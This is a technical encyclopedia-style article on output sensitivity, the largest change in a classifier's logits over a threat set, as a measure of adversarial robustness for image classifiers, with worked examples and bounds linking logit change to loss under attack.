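# Output sensitivity as a measure of adversarial robustness: the largest change in a network's logits over a threat set

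## What output sensitivity measures

Output sensitivity measures how far an attacker can move a neural network's outputs by making small, permitted changes to the input. It is used to study adversarial robustness, a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs. For a single input, output sensitivity is the distance between the network's original outputs and the most distant outputs that any permitted change can produce. Averaging these distances over a sample of inputs gives one number for the whole network. Researchers have used that number to limit the damage an attack can do, and as a penalty during training. Most of the work concerns image classifiers.

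### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier assigns an input x, such as an image given as a list of pixel values, to one of several classes. Its layers first turn x into the features g(x), a list of numbers that are the activations of the layer just before the last. The final linear layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W to produce the logits h(x) = Wg(x), one raw score per class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. For training, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

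In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. For every network and sample they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about half of the images still received the right label after random noise had made them almost unreadable to people, while adversarial changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Testing with random noise therefore reveals little about what an attacker can do, which is why definitions in the field take a maximum over the permitted changes instead of an average.

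### Threat sets

The maximum is taken over the threat set C(x), the set of perturbed versions of x that the attacker may use. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) requires C(x) to contain x itself, since the attacker may leave x unchanged. If the network classifies x correctly, an adversarial example is a member of C(x) that the network puts in a different class. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses essentially the same definition, with C(x) given by a distance and a budget ε.

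The two most common threat sets are balls around x. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every input whose Euclidean distance from x is at most ε. An ℓ∞ ball contains every input in which no single number differs from x by more than ε. For the small colour photographs in the CIFAR datasets, with pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers often set the radius at 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Neither ball contains the other at these radii, because an ℓ2 attacker can change one number by 0.5, which is more than 8/255, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in the image by 8/255, a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

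Distances between pixel values match human perception badly. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but its ℓ2 distance from the original is large. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, used this observation to build an attack called stAdv. It moves pixels instead of changing their values, using a field of small displacements and a penalty that keeps neighbouring pixels moving together. Against a CIFAR-10 network with 93.16% accuracy, the attack succeeded 99.56% of the time.

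An attacker can also recolour an image. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) let the attacker choose one smooth function and apply it to the colour of every pixel, so that all the reds in an image might become slightly lighter together. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger than a pixel-by-pixel change and still go unnoticed. Their attack cut one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%.

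### Loss under attack and adversarial training

The standard way to score a network against a threat set is the loss under attack, which is the average loss when each input is replaced by the member of its threat set that makes the loss largest. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this quantity central to the subject. It describes robust training as an inner search for the worst perturbation and an outer search for network weights that keep the loss small under that perturbation.

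Mądry and colleagues ran the inner search with projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss, which is the same as projected gradient ascent on the loss. PGD starts at a random point in the threat set, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a small step in that direction, where the loss rises fastest. If the step leaves the threat set, PGD moves the point back to the nearest one in the set, and then it repeats. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient search comes close to the true maximum, but granted that rare higher peaks could exist. Adversarial training runs such a search throughout training and fits the network to the perturbed inputs it finds.

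Adversarial training often protects a network much less against attacks it was not trained on. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5. Its clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images it classified correctly, was 91.17%. Its robust accuracy, the same share under attack, was 69.7% for the ℓ2 attack used in training, 28.41% for an ℓ∞ attack and 2.08% for spatial distortion. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under all four of these three attacks and recolouring, was 1.24%. A low loss under one attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another, and part of the interest in output sensitivity comes from the search for a measure that carries over better between attacks.

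### The definition

For one input, output sensitivity is

S(x) = the maximum, over all x′ in C(x), of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length: square the change in each logit, add the squares, take the root. For a sample x₁, …, xₙ, it is the average of S(x₁), …, S(xₙ).

This formula does not use the correct label, so output sensitivity, unlike the loss under attack, can be computed on unlabelled data. It does depend on the threat set, so a value for output sensitivity cannot be interpreted without knowing which set was used.

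A simple example is the linear classifier h(x) = Wx with two inputs and three classes, where W has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The input is x = (1, 0.5), and the correct class is class 1. The logits are (2, 0.5, 0), so the classifier is correct with a margin of 1.5. The threat set is the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

A perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes the logits by Wδ = (2δ₁, δ₂, 0), a vector of length √(4δ₁² + δ₂²). A change to the first input moves the logits twice as far as an equal change to the second, so the attacker does best to change only the first, by as much as allowed. With δ = (0.5, 0) or δ = (−0.5, 0) the logits move by 1.0, and no other permitted δ moves them farther, so the output sensitivity is 1.0.

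For a linear classifier and an ℓ2 ball, output sensitivity equals the radius times the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Here that factor is 2, so output sensitivity is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. *Parseval Networks* (2017) likewise gives the matrix norm of a linear layer's weights as the most its output can change per unit of input change. A linear classifier's output sensitivity is the same for every input because x cancels out of h(x + δ) − h(x). For deep networks, S(x) varies from one input to the next.

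### How far the outputs move, and how bad the answer gets

Output sensitivity is a distance, while the loss under attack is a cost. The worked example shows how the two come apart:

| Perturbation δ | Logits | Distance moved | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.306 |
| (0.5, 0) | (3, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.124 |
| (−0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.680 |
| about (−0.475, 0.157) | about (1.05, 0.66, 0) | 0.96 | 0.705 |

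Two perturbations change the logits by the maximum distance of 1.0. One raises the correct logit and makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The other lowers the correct logit and more than doubles the loss. The attacker's best choice is a third perturbation, which moves the logits slightly less but raises the logit of class 2 as well as lowering the correct one. Class 1 keeps the largest logit throughout the threat set, so the classifier is always correct there despite a sensitivity of 1.0.

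With a single output, the largest possible change in the output also gives the largest possible rise in the loss. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of a score, xᵀw. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives its worst-case loss over an ℓ∞ ball of radius c as ln(1 + exp(−y·xᵀw + c‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The term c‖w‖₁ is the classifier's output sensitivity, the farthest the score can move within the ball. The score can only go up or down, and one of those directions always raises the loss, so the attacker can use the full sensitivity. Three logits can move in many directions, some of them harmless, so output sensitivity is then a more pessimistic measure than worst-case loss. Theoretical work uses it to bound the rise in loss, since the loss cannot rise far if the logits cannot move far.

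Output sensitivity measures how much a network's logits can change over the threat set, not whether its predictions are correct. A network that gives the same logits for every input has an output sensitivity of zero but is useless as a classifier, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

### Variation

One can also drop the clean output from the comparison and take the largest distance between the outputs at any two points of the threat set:

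V(x) = the maximum, over all x′ and x″ in C(x), of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced this quantity in their 2022 work and called it variation. In the language of geometry, output sensitivity is the radius of the set of reachable outputs, measured from the clean output, and variation is the diameter of that set. As with a circle, the two differ by a factor of at most two:

S(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ 2·S(x)

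The proof takes two steps.

1. *Lower bound.* The threat set contains x, so x″ = x is one of the choices open in the definition of V(x). With that choice the largest distance is S(x), and a maximum over more choices cannot be smaller.
2. *Upper bound.* Take any x′ and x″ in C(x). By the triangle inequality, the distance from h(x′) to h(x″) is at most the distance from h(x′) to h(x) plus the distance from h(x) to h(x″). Each of these is at most S(x), so their sum is at most 2·S(x).

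Both inequalities still hold after averaging over a sample. Dai and colleagues use this argument in their 2025 paper to connect their penalty with the earlier one.

Neither bound can be tightened in general. In the worked example, the logits (3, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) lie 2.0 apart, so variation is exactly twice the sensitivity, as it is for any linear classifier with a threat set symmetric around x. If the attacker may only raise the first input number, by up to 0.5, the reachable logits run from (2, 0.5, 0) to (3, 0.5, 0), and sensitivity and variation are both 1.0. A published variation of 2 can correspond to an output sensitivity anywhere between 1 and 2, so comparing figures across papers requires knowing which quantity each paper reports.

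### Logits or features

Researchers also measure the distance between features, one layer before the logits. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained on one task and reused on another by fitting only a new final layer. Their adversarial sensitivity (AS) score is the largest feature distance ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂, averaged over a sample. Since the final layer is linear, the logits can move by at most the largest singular value of W times the distance that the features move. The worked example has no hidden layers, so the features are the inputs themselves. They can move by 0.5, and W can double that distance, so the logits can move by at most 1.

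The feature version suits reuse because it depends only on the part of the network that stays fixed, but it doesn't measure the effect of the final layer. Nern and colleagues fitted a CIFAR-10 classifier on the same fixed features twice, once with a penalty on large weights and once without. The AS score was 0.98 both times because the features were the same, but the increase in loss under attack was 0.74 without the penalty and 0.46 with it.

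In the 2022 paper on variation, h is the feature extractor and g is the classifier on top, the reverse of the convention in Nern and colleagues and in the 2025 paper. The 2022 paper defines variation in terms of features, but in the main experiments Dai and colleagues counted every layer of the network as part of the feature extractor, so the variation they penalised there is a distance between logits.

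### From 2018 to 2025

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013, also bounded how much a network's output can change, using the norms of its layers. *Parseval Networks* notes that such a bound can grow exponentially with depth. These bounds also cover all possible inputs, whereas output sensitivity concerns only the neighbourhoods of actual data points.

In 2018, several groups used different measures of output change in training. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added to the training loss a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial counterpart. They chose the counterpart to raise the classification loss, so the penalty covers only the logit change at that point and can miss a larger change elsewhere in the threat set.

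de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, used the phrase "sensitivity to adversarial attacks" for the largest change in one output per unit of ℓ∞ input change, in the limit of very small changes and over all possible inputs. For an ordinary unit (a ReLU) this is the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to grow with the number of inputs. The paper proposed Gaussian-shaped units whose sensitivity depends only on their largest scaling factor.

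Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, measured the volume of a box enclosing all the outputs reachable under ℓ∞ perturbations, and added a term based on this volume to the training loss. The exact box was too slow to compute during training, so they used a faster method that overestimates it.

Variation and the AS score followed in 2022, each with a theorem that connects it to the loss under attack. The 2025 paper by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues returned to the distance from the clean output, this time using the true maximum over the threat set. They named the penalty adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), and they call the distance itself "adversarial sensitivity" when discussing their measurements. The older squared penalty is also still in use. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports that it raises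 robustness but visibly lowers clean accuracy, and proposes matching the relative sizes of the logits instead of their absolute sizes.

Applied to the worked example, these measures give quite different numbers:

| Measure | Source | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output sensitivity | Dai and colleagues, 2025 | largest logit distance from the clean output | 1.0 |
| Variation | Dai and colleagues, 2022 | largest logit distance between two perturbed outputs | 2.0 |
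| AS score | Nern and colleagues | largest feature distance from the clean features | 0.5 |
| Logit pairing | Kannan and colleagues | squared logit distance at the loss-maximising point | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity to adversarial attacks | de Alfaro | largest change in one logit per unit of ℓ∞ input change | 2 |
| Box volume | Wang and colleagues | product of the ranges of the logits | 0 |

The last row is zero because no perturbation can change the third logit. A volume is a product, so one constant output makes it zero, however much the others change. A distance adds up the changes in the logits, so the 1.0 in the first row stays the same however many constant logits the classifier has.

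## How a limit on output change limits the extra loss under attack

A classifier's loss depends on the input only through the logits. The loss gap, which is the loss under attack minus the loss on unperturbed inputs, is therefore at most the output sensitivity times the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the logits.

### From logit distance to loss

Let ℓ(z, y) be the loss at logits z when the correct class is y. The loss has Lipschitz constant M₁ if, for every pair of logit vectors a and b,

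|ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(b, y)| ≤ M₁ · ‖a − b‖₂

For one input x, the argument has three steps.

1. *Pick the worst perturbation.* Let x* be the member of C(x) with the largest loss. The attacker raises the loss by ℓ(h(x*), y) − ℓ(h(x), y).
2. *Turn loss into distance.* By the Lipschitz condition, this rise is at most M₁ · ‖h(x*) − h(x)‖₂.
3. *Replace the distance by its maximum.* Since x* lies in C(x), the distance is at most S(x), so the rise is at most M₁ · S(x).

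Averaging over a sample shows that the sample's loss gap is at most M₁ times its output sensitivity. This bound is deterministic and holds for any set of inputs, including the training set.

Nern and colleagues prove the same inequality for features in their Lemma 1. The loss gap on the sample is at most M₁ · L(W) times the AS score, where L(W) limits how much the final layer can stretch a change in the features. For Euclidean distance between logits, L(W) is the largest singular value of W. For ℓ∞ distance (the largest change in any one logit), it is the length of the longest row of W. For ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), it is the sum of the row lengths. The Lipschitz constant M₁ must be defined with the same distance.

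### The Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy

The logarithm alone has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit near zero, but softmax followed by cross-entropy does have one. The gradient of this combined loss with respect to the logits is the vector of softmax probabilities p minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) also uses this gradient.

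Let q = 1 − p_y be the total probability the network gives to the wrong classes. The loss gradient with respect to the logits has entry −q for the correct class, and its other entries are non-negative and add up to q. The squares of the other entries add up to at most q², so the squared length of the gradient is at most 2q². The loss therefore changes at a rate of at most √2 · q per unit of Euclidean distance in the logits, and since q is below 1, √2 is a Lipschitz constant for the loss. No smaller constant works for all logits, because a network that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class has a gradient close to (−1, 1, 0, …, 0), whose length is √2.

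For ℓ∞ distance, the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is 2q, so the constant is 2. For ℓ1 distance, it is the largest absolute entry, which is q, so the constant is 1.

Nern and colleagues reach the constant 2 without derivatives. They write the difference ℓ(a, y) − ℓ(b, y) as

(b_y − a_y) − ln Σ p_j(a) · exp(b_j − a_j)

and use Jensen's inequality to replace the logarithm by the plain average Σ p_j(a)(b_j − a_j). Both remaining parts are at most the largest change in any logit, which gives 2. Their printed proof puts absolute values around both sides when it applies Jensen's inequality. That line is false for some a and b, since Jensen's inequality works in one direction only. The lemma survives, because the one-sided argument holds for every pair of logit vectors, and swapping a and b supplies the other side.

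In the worked example, the output sensitivity is 1.0, so the loss can rise by at most √2 × 1.0 = 1.41. It actually rises by 0.40, from 0.306 to about 0.705. The feature version of the bound gives the same 1.41 with Euclidean distance (√2 × 2 × 0.5), 2.0 with ℓ∞ distance (2 × 2 × 0.5) and 1.5 with ℓ1 distance (1 × 3 × 0.5).

Most of the difference between 0.40 and 1.41 comes from the constant √2. The loss changes that fast only when a classifier is confidently wrong, and this one gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.494 everywhere in the threat set. Its loss therefore never changes faster than √2 × 0.506, or about 0.72 per unit of output change. Using 0.72 in place of 1.41 would halve the limit, but finding 0.72 requires already knowing the worst loss.

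The limit is also loose because the Euclidean distance includes changes that don't affect the loss. If all ten logits of a classifier rise by 1, the distance is √10, about 3.2, but the softmax probabilities and the loss stay the same. The entries of the loss gradient with respect to the logits sum to zero, so the inequality still holds if we subtract the average change from each logit's change before measuring the distance. In the worked example, this lowers the largest distance from 1.0 to 0.85 and the limit on the rise in loss from 1.41 to 1.20.

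Nern and colleagues list other losses that satisfy the condition, including the logistic, hinge, Huber and quantile losses. For regression, they use a loss they call the mean square error and give it the constant 1, but their formula is the unsquared Euclidean distance between prediction and target. The slope of the squared distance grows with the error, so it has a Lipschitz constant only if the errors are bounded.

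### From a sample to the population

The inequality so far applies to the inputs at hand, but a defender usually cares about the expected loss gap over the distribution of future inputs. Hoeffding's inequality relates the average gap on a sample to this expected gap. If n independent numbers all lie in an interval of length R, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²/R²).

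The numbers in question are the rises in loss, one for each input. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M₂. A rise cannot be negative, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged, so every rise lies in an interval of length M₂. Setting Hoeffding's probability equal to a chosen risk ρ and solving for t gives

t = M₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

Theorem 1 of Nern and colleagues combines this with the feature inequality. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

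expected loss gap ≤ M₁ · L(W) · (AS score on the sample) + M₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

For M₂ = 1, a sample of 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.043. With 10,000 inputs it falls to 0.014. The theorem limits the gap only from above, so a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is enough. This replaces ln(2/ρ) with ln(1/ρ) and lowers the 0.043 to 0.039.

The inputs must be independent draws from the distribution, and the network must be fixed before they are drawn. Training a network to limit how much its logits change on 1,000 particular images can leave it just as sensitive on other inputs, and the average over those images would then be far too low. This is why the average is measured on held-out data. Choosing among networks with the held-out data also breaks the condition, but this is easy to fix. If someone compares 100 saved versions of a network on the same 1,000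 inputs and keeps the best, dividing ρ by 100 makes the statement hold for all 100 at once and raises the sampling term from 0.043 to 0.064.

Both sides of the inequality also involve true maxima over the threat set. If a search doesn't find the largest logit distance, it underestimates that distance, and the right-hand side is no longer guaranteed to limit the extra loss.

### A loss that is both bounded and Lipschitz

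The theorem requires a loss with both an upper limit M₂ and a Lipschitz constant M₁, and the two most familiar losses each lack one of these. Cross-entropy has a Lipschitz constant, but it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class goes to zero. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in the logits can change which one is largest and so change the loss by 1.

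Nern and colleagues require both conditions only for logits the network can produce. Image pixels lie between 0 and 1, and a continuous network's outputs are bounded on such inputs, so some M₂ always exists for cross-entropy. However, M₂ can be large enough to make the bound too loose to be useful. If the network can reach a cross-entropy of 20 on some image, the sampling term for 1,000 inputs is 0.86, and bringing it back to 0.043 takes 400,000 inputs.

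Hoeffding's inequality only needs a limit on the rise in cross-entropy, though, and output sensitivity gives one. If S(x) is at most B for every input, the rise is between 0 and √2 · B, however large the loss is. In the worked example, S(x) is 1.0 for every input, so the expected output sensitivity is exactly 1.0, and the limit of 1.41 holds for any distribution of inputs with no sampling term. For a deep network, B is usually unknown, because S(x) varies and nobody has checked every input.

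A simpler fix is to clip the cross-entropy, replacing every value above a chosen cap with the cap. Clipping cannot make a function steeper, so the Lipschitz constant is still √2, and M₂ is now the cap. A cap of ln 2 is a natural choice because a classifier that gets an input wrong gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which makes the cross-entropy at least ln 2. Dividing the clipped loss by ln 2 gives a loss between 0 and 1 that equals 1 on every misclassified input, so its average is at least the error rate. The Lipschitz constant of this loss is √2 / ln 2, or about 2.04.

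The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or less, 0 when the margin is at least a chosen width γ, and falls linearly in between. Moving the logits by a distance d changes the margin by at most √2 · d, so the ramp loss has Lipschitz constant √2 / γ. It too is never smaller than the 0-1 loss.

With a loss of this kind, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the loss under attack itself instead of to the gap, and every term on the right is then something one can measure. With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence,

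expected error rate under attack ≤ average clean ramp loss + (√2 / γ) · output sensitivity + 0.043

The width γ must be fixed in advance, like the network. A small γ keeps the clean ramp loss low but multiplies the sensitivity by a larger number. In the worked example the margin is 1.5, so with γ = 1.5 the clean ramp loss is 0, and the limit on the ramp loss under attack is √2 / 1.5 = 0.94. The smallest margin the attacker can force is 0.38, which gives a ramp loss of 0.75. A limit below 1 for a single input implies a positive margin throughout the threat set, so the classifier is correct on that input under every permitted perturbation.

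### Two attacks

In the 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues compare the losses of one network under two attacks, with threat sets C₁(x) and C₂(x). Let S₁(x) and S₂(x) be the output sensitivities for these sets, and suppose that the first attack causes the larger expected loss. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M₁ · (average of S₁(x) + S₂(x)) + M₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

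The proof adapts the one by Nern and colleagues. By the Lipschitz condition, the two worst-case losses at x differ by at most M₁ times the distance between two perturbed outputs, one from each threat set. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from the first perturbed output to the clean output plus the distance from the clean output to the second. These two distances are at most S₁(x) and S₂(x), respectively.

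The proof makes an error in applying Hoeffding's inequality. It assumes that the difference between the two worst-case losses lies in an interval of length M₂. But the first attack may do more harm on some inputs and the second on others, so the difference can lie anywhere from −M₂ to M₂, an interval of length 2M₂. This doubles the sampling term, from 0.043 to 0.086 for M₂ = 1 and 1,000 inputs. If one threat set contains the other, the difference never changes sign, and an interval of length M₂ is correct.

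The theorem is still correct, because a small change to the proof recovers the smaller term. The change is to replace every negative difference with zero before applying Hoeffding's inequality. The resulting values lie between 0 and M₂, their expected value is at least the expected difference, and each is still at most M₁ · (S₁(x) + S₂(x)). The rest of the proof is unchanged.

We can also drop S₂ from the theorem whenever the second threat set contains the unperturbed input, as threat sets normally do. The loss under attack 2 is then at least the clean loss, so the loss under attack 1 exceeds it by at most the gap between attack 1 and the clean loss. That gap is at most M₁ times the average of S₁(x). In the worked example, with ℓ2 balls of radius 0.5 and 0.25 as the first and second threat sets, the worst losses are 0.705 and 0.474, a difference of 0.23. The sensitivities are 1.0 and 0.5,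 so the theorem gives a limit of √2 × 1.5 = 2.12, while the first sensitivity alone gives 1.41. A defender who does not know which attack is worse can use the larger of the two average sensitivities.

Corollary 3.2 of the 2025 paper compares the clean loss with the union loss, where the attacker may choose from either threat set for each input. The proof first uses the larger of S₁(x) and S₂(x), which is the output sensitivity for the combined threat set, and then replaces it with their sum. If the second set in the worked example is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, its sensitivity is 0.67. The sum then gives a limit of 2.36, compared with 1.41 from the larger value, but the sum is easier to split into one training penalty per attack. Since the union loss is never below the clean loss, the sampling term in this corollary needs no correction.

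Dai and colleagues' conference slides give an informal version of the corollary. They define a "radius" for each attack as the expected output sensitivity over all inputs, and the limit is M times the sum of the radii plus an unspecified constant C. C can be zero when the radii are expected values, because the three-step argument applies to each input and taking expectations preserves the inequality. A sampling term is needed only when one estimates the radii from data.

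These results all compare losses of the same network. Dai and colleagues note that their theory does not cover comparisons between different networks, such as a robust network before and after fine-tuning. A fall in output sensitivity during fine-tuning lowers the limit on the extra loss under attack, but the clean loss may also have risen.

### From a known attack to an unknown one

The two-attack results require sensitivities for the attacks in question, and a defender cannot measure the sensitivity for an attack that nobody has invented. The 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues addresses this problem. The defender trains against a known threat set K(x), and the attacker later uses a strictly larger set T(x). The gap between the expected loss under T and the loss that the defender measured on the training sample under K splits into two parts:

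(expected loss under T − expected loss under K) + (expected loss under K − sample loss under K)

Earlier work had studied the second difference, which arises from the finite sample. Dai and colleagues limit the first difference by the variation over T. The worst point in K(x) and the worst point in T(x) both lie in T(x), so the distance between their outputs is at most the variation over T. Multiplying this variation by the Lipschitz constant of the loss gives the limit. If one measures variation on features, the limit is also multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the classifier on top. The limit has no sampling term because variation here is an expected value over all inputs. The probability in the theorem concerns the training data. If a training method produces networks with low variation over T with probability 1 − δ, then the limit holds with the same probability.

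In the worked example, with balls of radius 0.25 and 0.5, the variation over the larger ball is 2.0, which limits the extra loss to 2.83. Output sensitivity over T gives a smaller limit, 1.41. Its limit is never the larger of the two, because output sensitivity is never larger than variation.

The variation over T is still unknown, so the paper introduces an expansion function, an idea that Dai and colleagues take from research on networks that must cope with data from a new distribution. An expansion function s converts variation over the known set into a limit on variation over the larger one. It has to satisfy three conditions:

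- s never decreases, and s(v) is at least v;
- s(0) = 0, and s(v) approaches 0 as v does;
- for every network in the class under consideration, the variation over T is at most s applied to the variation over K.

If such a function exists, the loss under T exceeds the loss under K by at most M₁ · s(variation over K), multiplied by the extra factor if the variation is measured in features. Since s never decreases, a defender can lower this limit by reducing the variation over K, without knowing T.

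Whether an expansion function s exists depends on the threat sets and the class of networks. If K and T are the same, s(v) = v works. If K(x) contains only x, the variation over K is zero for every network while the variation over T can take any value, so no s exists unless the class contains only networks with constant features. Training on clean inputs alone therefore gives the defender no way to bound the variation over T.

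For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists when K is an ℓp ball and T adds a second ball of another type. Their theorem assumes a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the weight matrix. The result also follows without this assumption, because a linear map's variation over a ball is proportional to the ball's radius. If T fits inside K scaled up by a factor of r, then s(v) = r · v is an expansion function. For CIFAR-sized images, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, so a defender who knows the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and wants to cover the ℓ∞ ball can use s(v) = 3.5v. In the opposite direction, the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 fits inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, which is about 16 times as large as 8/255, so s(v) = 16v. For the same measured variation, the limit on the unknown attack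 is much weaker in the second case, although this is a worst case over all linear maps.

The argument fails for networks with hidden layers, because their output change need not grow in proportion to the input change. Suppose all the data sit at x = 0, the known threat set K is the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, and the larger set T runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A single ReLU unit can compute the function k · max(0, x − 0.25), which is zero throughout K and reaches 0.25k on T. As k grows, its variation over T grows without limit while its variation over K stays at zero, so no expansion function covers a class that contains all such functions. Dai and colleagues say that it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks, and that their limits can be loose and may predict the loss under an unforeseen attack poorly. Their evidence for real networks is that the variations they measured on trained networks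 stayed under a straight line.

### A quadratic limit

The linear limit charges every unit of logit movement at the rate √2, even when the classifier is confident and right and its loss is nearly flat. You and Lee use the actual slope at the clean input and add a correction for the curve. Let Δ = h(x′) − h(x) be the logit change and g the gradient of the loss at the clean logits. Their result is

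ℓ(h(x′), y) ≤ ℓ(h(x), y) + g · Δ + ¼ ‖Δ‖₂²

This bound comes from a second-order Taylor expansion whose last term is ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at some point between the two logit vectors. The constant ¼ follows because ΔᵀHΔ is at most ½‖Δ‖₂², as You and Lee prove.

For softmax cross-entropy, ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of the logit change for a class drawn at random with the softmax probabilities. If the lowest and highest logit changes are u and v, this variance is at most (v − u)²/4. Since (v − u)² ≤ 2(u² + v²) ≤ 2‖Δ‖₂², the variance is at most ‖Δ‖₂²/2. The variance equals this bound when two classes each have probability one half and their logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so no constant below ¼ would work for all networks.

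Replacing the logit change by its largest possible length gives a limit in terms of output sensitivity:

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖₂ · S(x) + ¼ · S(x)²

In the worked example, the softmax probabilities at the clean input are 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100, so g = (−0.264, 0.164, 0.100), which has length 0.33. The limit on the extra loss is therefore 0.33 + 0.25 = 0.58. The linear version gives a limit of 1.41, and the loss actually rises by 0.40.

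Using the direction of the logit change tightens the limit further, but it requires more information than the sensitivity provides. The table gives the limits on the rise in loss for the worked example.

| Limit on the rise in loss | What one has to know | Value |
|---|---|---|
| √2 · S(x) | output sensitivity | 1.41 |
| ‖g‖₂ · S(x) + ¼ S(x)² | output sensitivity, clean logits, label | 0.58 |
| largest g · Δ + ¼‖Δ‖₂² | the full set of reachable logits, label | 0.52 |
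| largest g · Δ + (v − u)²/8 | the full set of reachable logits, label | 0.43 |
| actual rise | the worst perturbation | 0.40 |

The 0.43 comes from using the variance limit (v − u)²/4 directly, without converting it to Euclidean length. You and Lee also stress that cross-entropy is convex in the logits. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the rise is at least the largest value of g · Δ, which is 0.28 here.

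The quadratic limit is tighter than the linear one only when S(x) is below 4(√2 − ‖g‖₂), which is 4.35 in the worked example. This crossover never exceeds 5.7, and it is close to zero for an input that the network gets confidently wrong, because ‖g‖₂ is then already close to √2. Both limits are valid for every input, so one can use whichever is smaller for each.

Unlike the linear limit, the quadratic limit requires labelled data, because the gradient g depends on the correct class. A published average sensitivity is also no longer enough to compute the limit for a sample, because the average of S(x)² is generally not the square of the average of S(x). For example, if one input has sensitivity 0 and another has sensitivity 2, the average is 1 but the average of the squares is 2, so the quadratic term is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

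In training, You and Lee evaluate this expression at a perturbation found by an existing attack. The expression is an upper limit on the loss at that perturbation, but it might not limit the loss under a stronger attack elsewhere in the threat set. Limiting that loss would require maximising the expression itself over the threat set.

### Losses without a Lipschitz constant

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) does not use the Lipschitz condition. Chu considers an attacker who may move inputs by different distances as long as the average distance stays within ε, so the attacker can leave most inputs unchanged and move a few a long way. The attacker in the earlier sections, who may move each input by up to ε, is a limiting case in the same theory.

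Chu defines a rate function as the largest rise in loss at a data point when the input moves by at most t. The maximum of these functions over all data points is a curve that starts at zero and never falls. The certificate is the value at ε of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. The certificate uses a concave curve because the attacker can move some inputs more than others. If moving an input by 1 raises its loss by 1, then moving half of the inputs by 1 raises the average loss by a half for an average movement of a half. The loss need not be smooth or even continuous.

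For the 0-1 loss, the rate function in the worked example is 0 up to a distance of 1.5 / √5 = 0.67, where the nearest input with a wrong answer lies, and 1 beyond it. The lowest concave curve above this function rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.67 and is flat afterwards, so its height at ε = 0.5 is 0.75. If every input in the population were a copy of this one, the shared-budget attacker could push three quarters of them to the edge of the wrong class, whereas an attacker limited to 0.5 per input could not change any answers.

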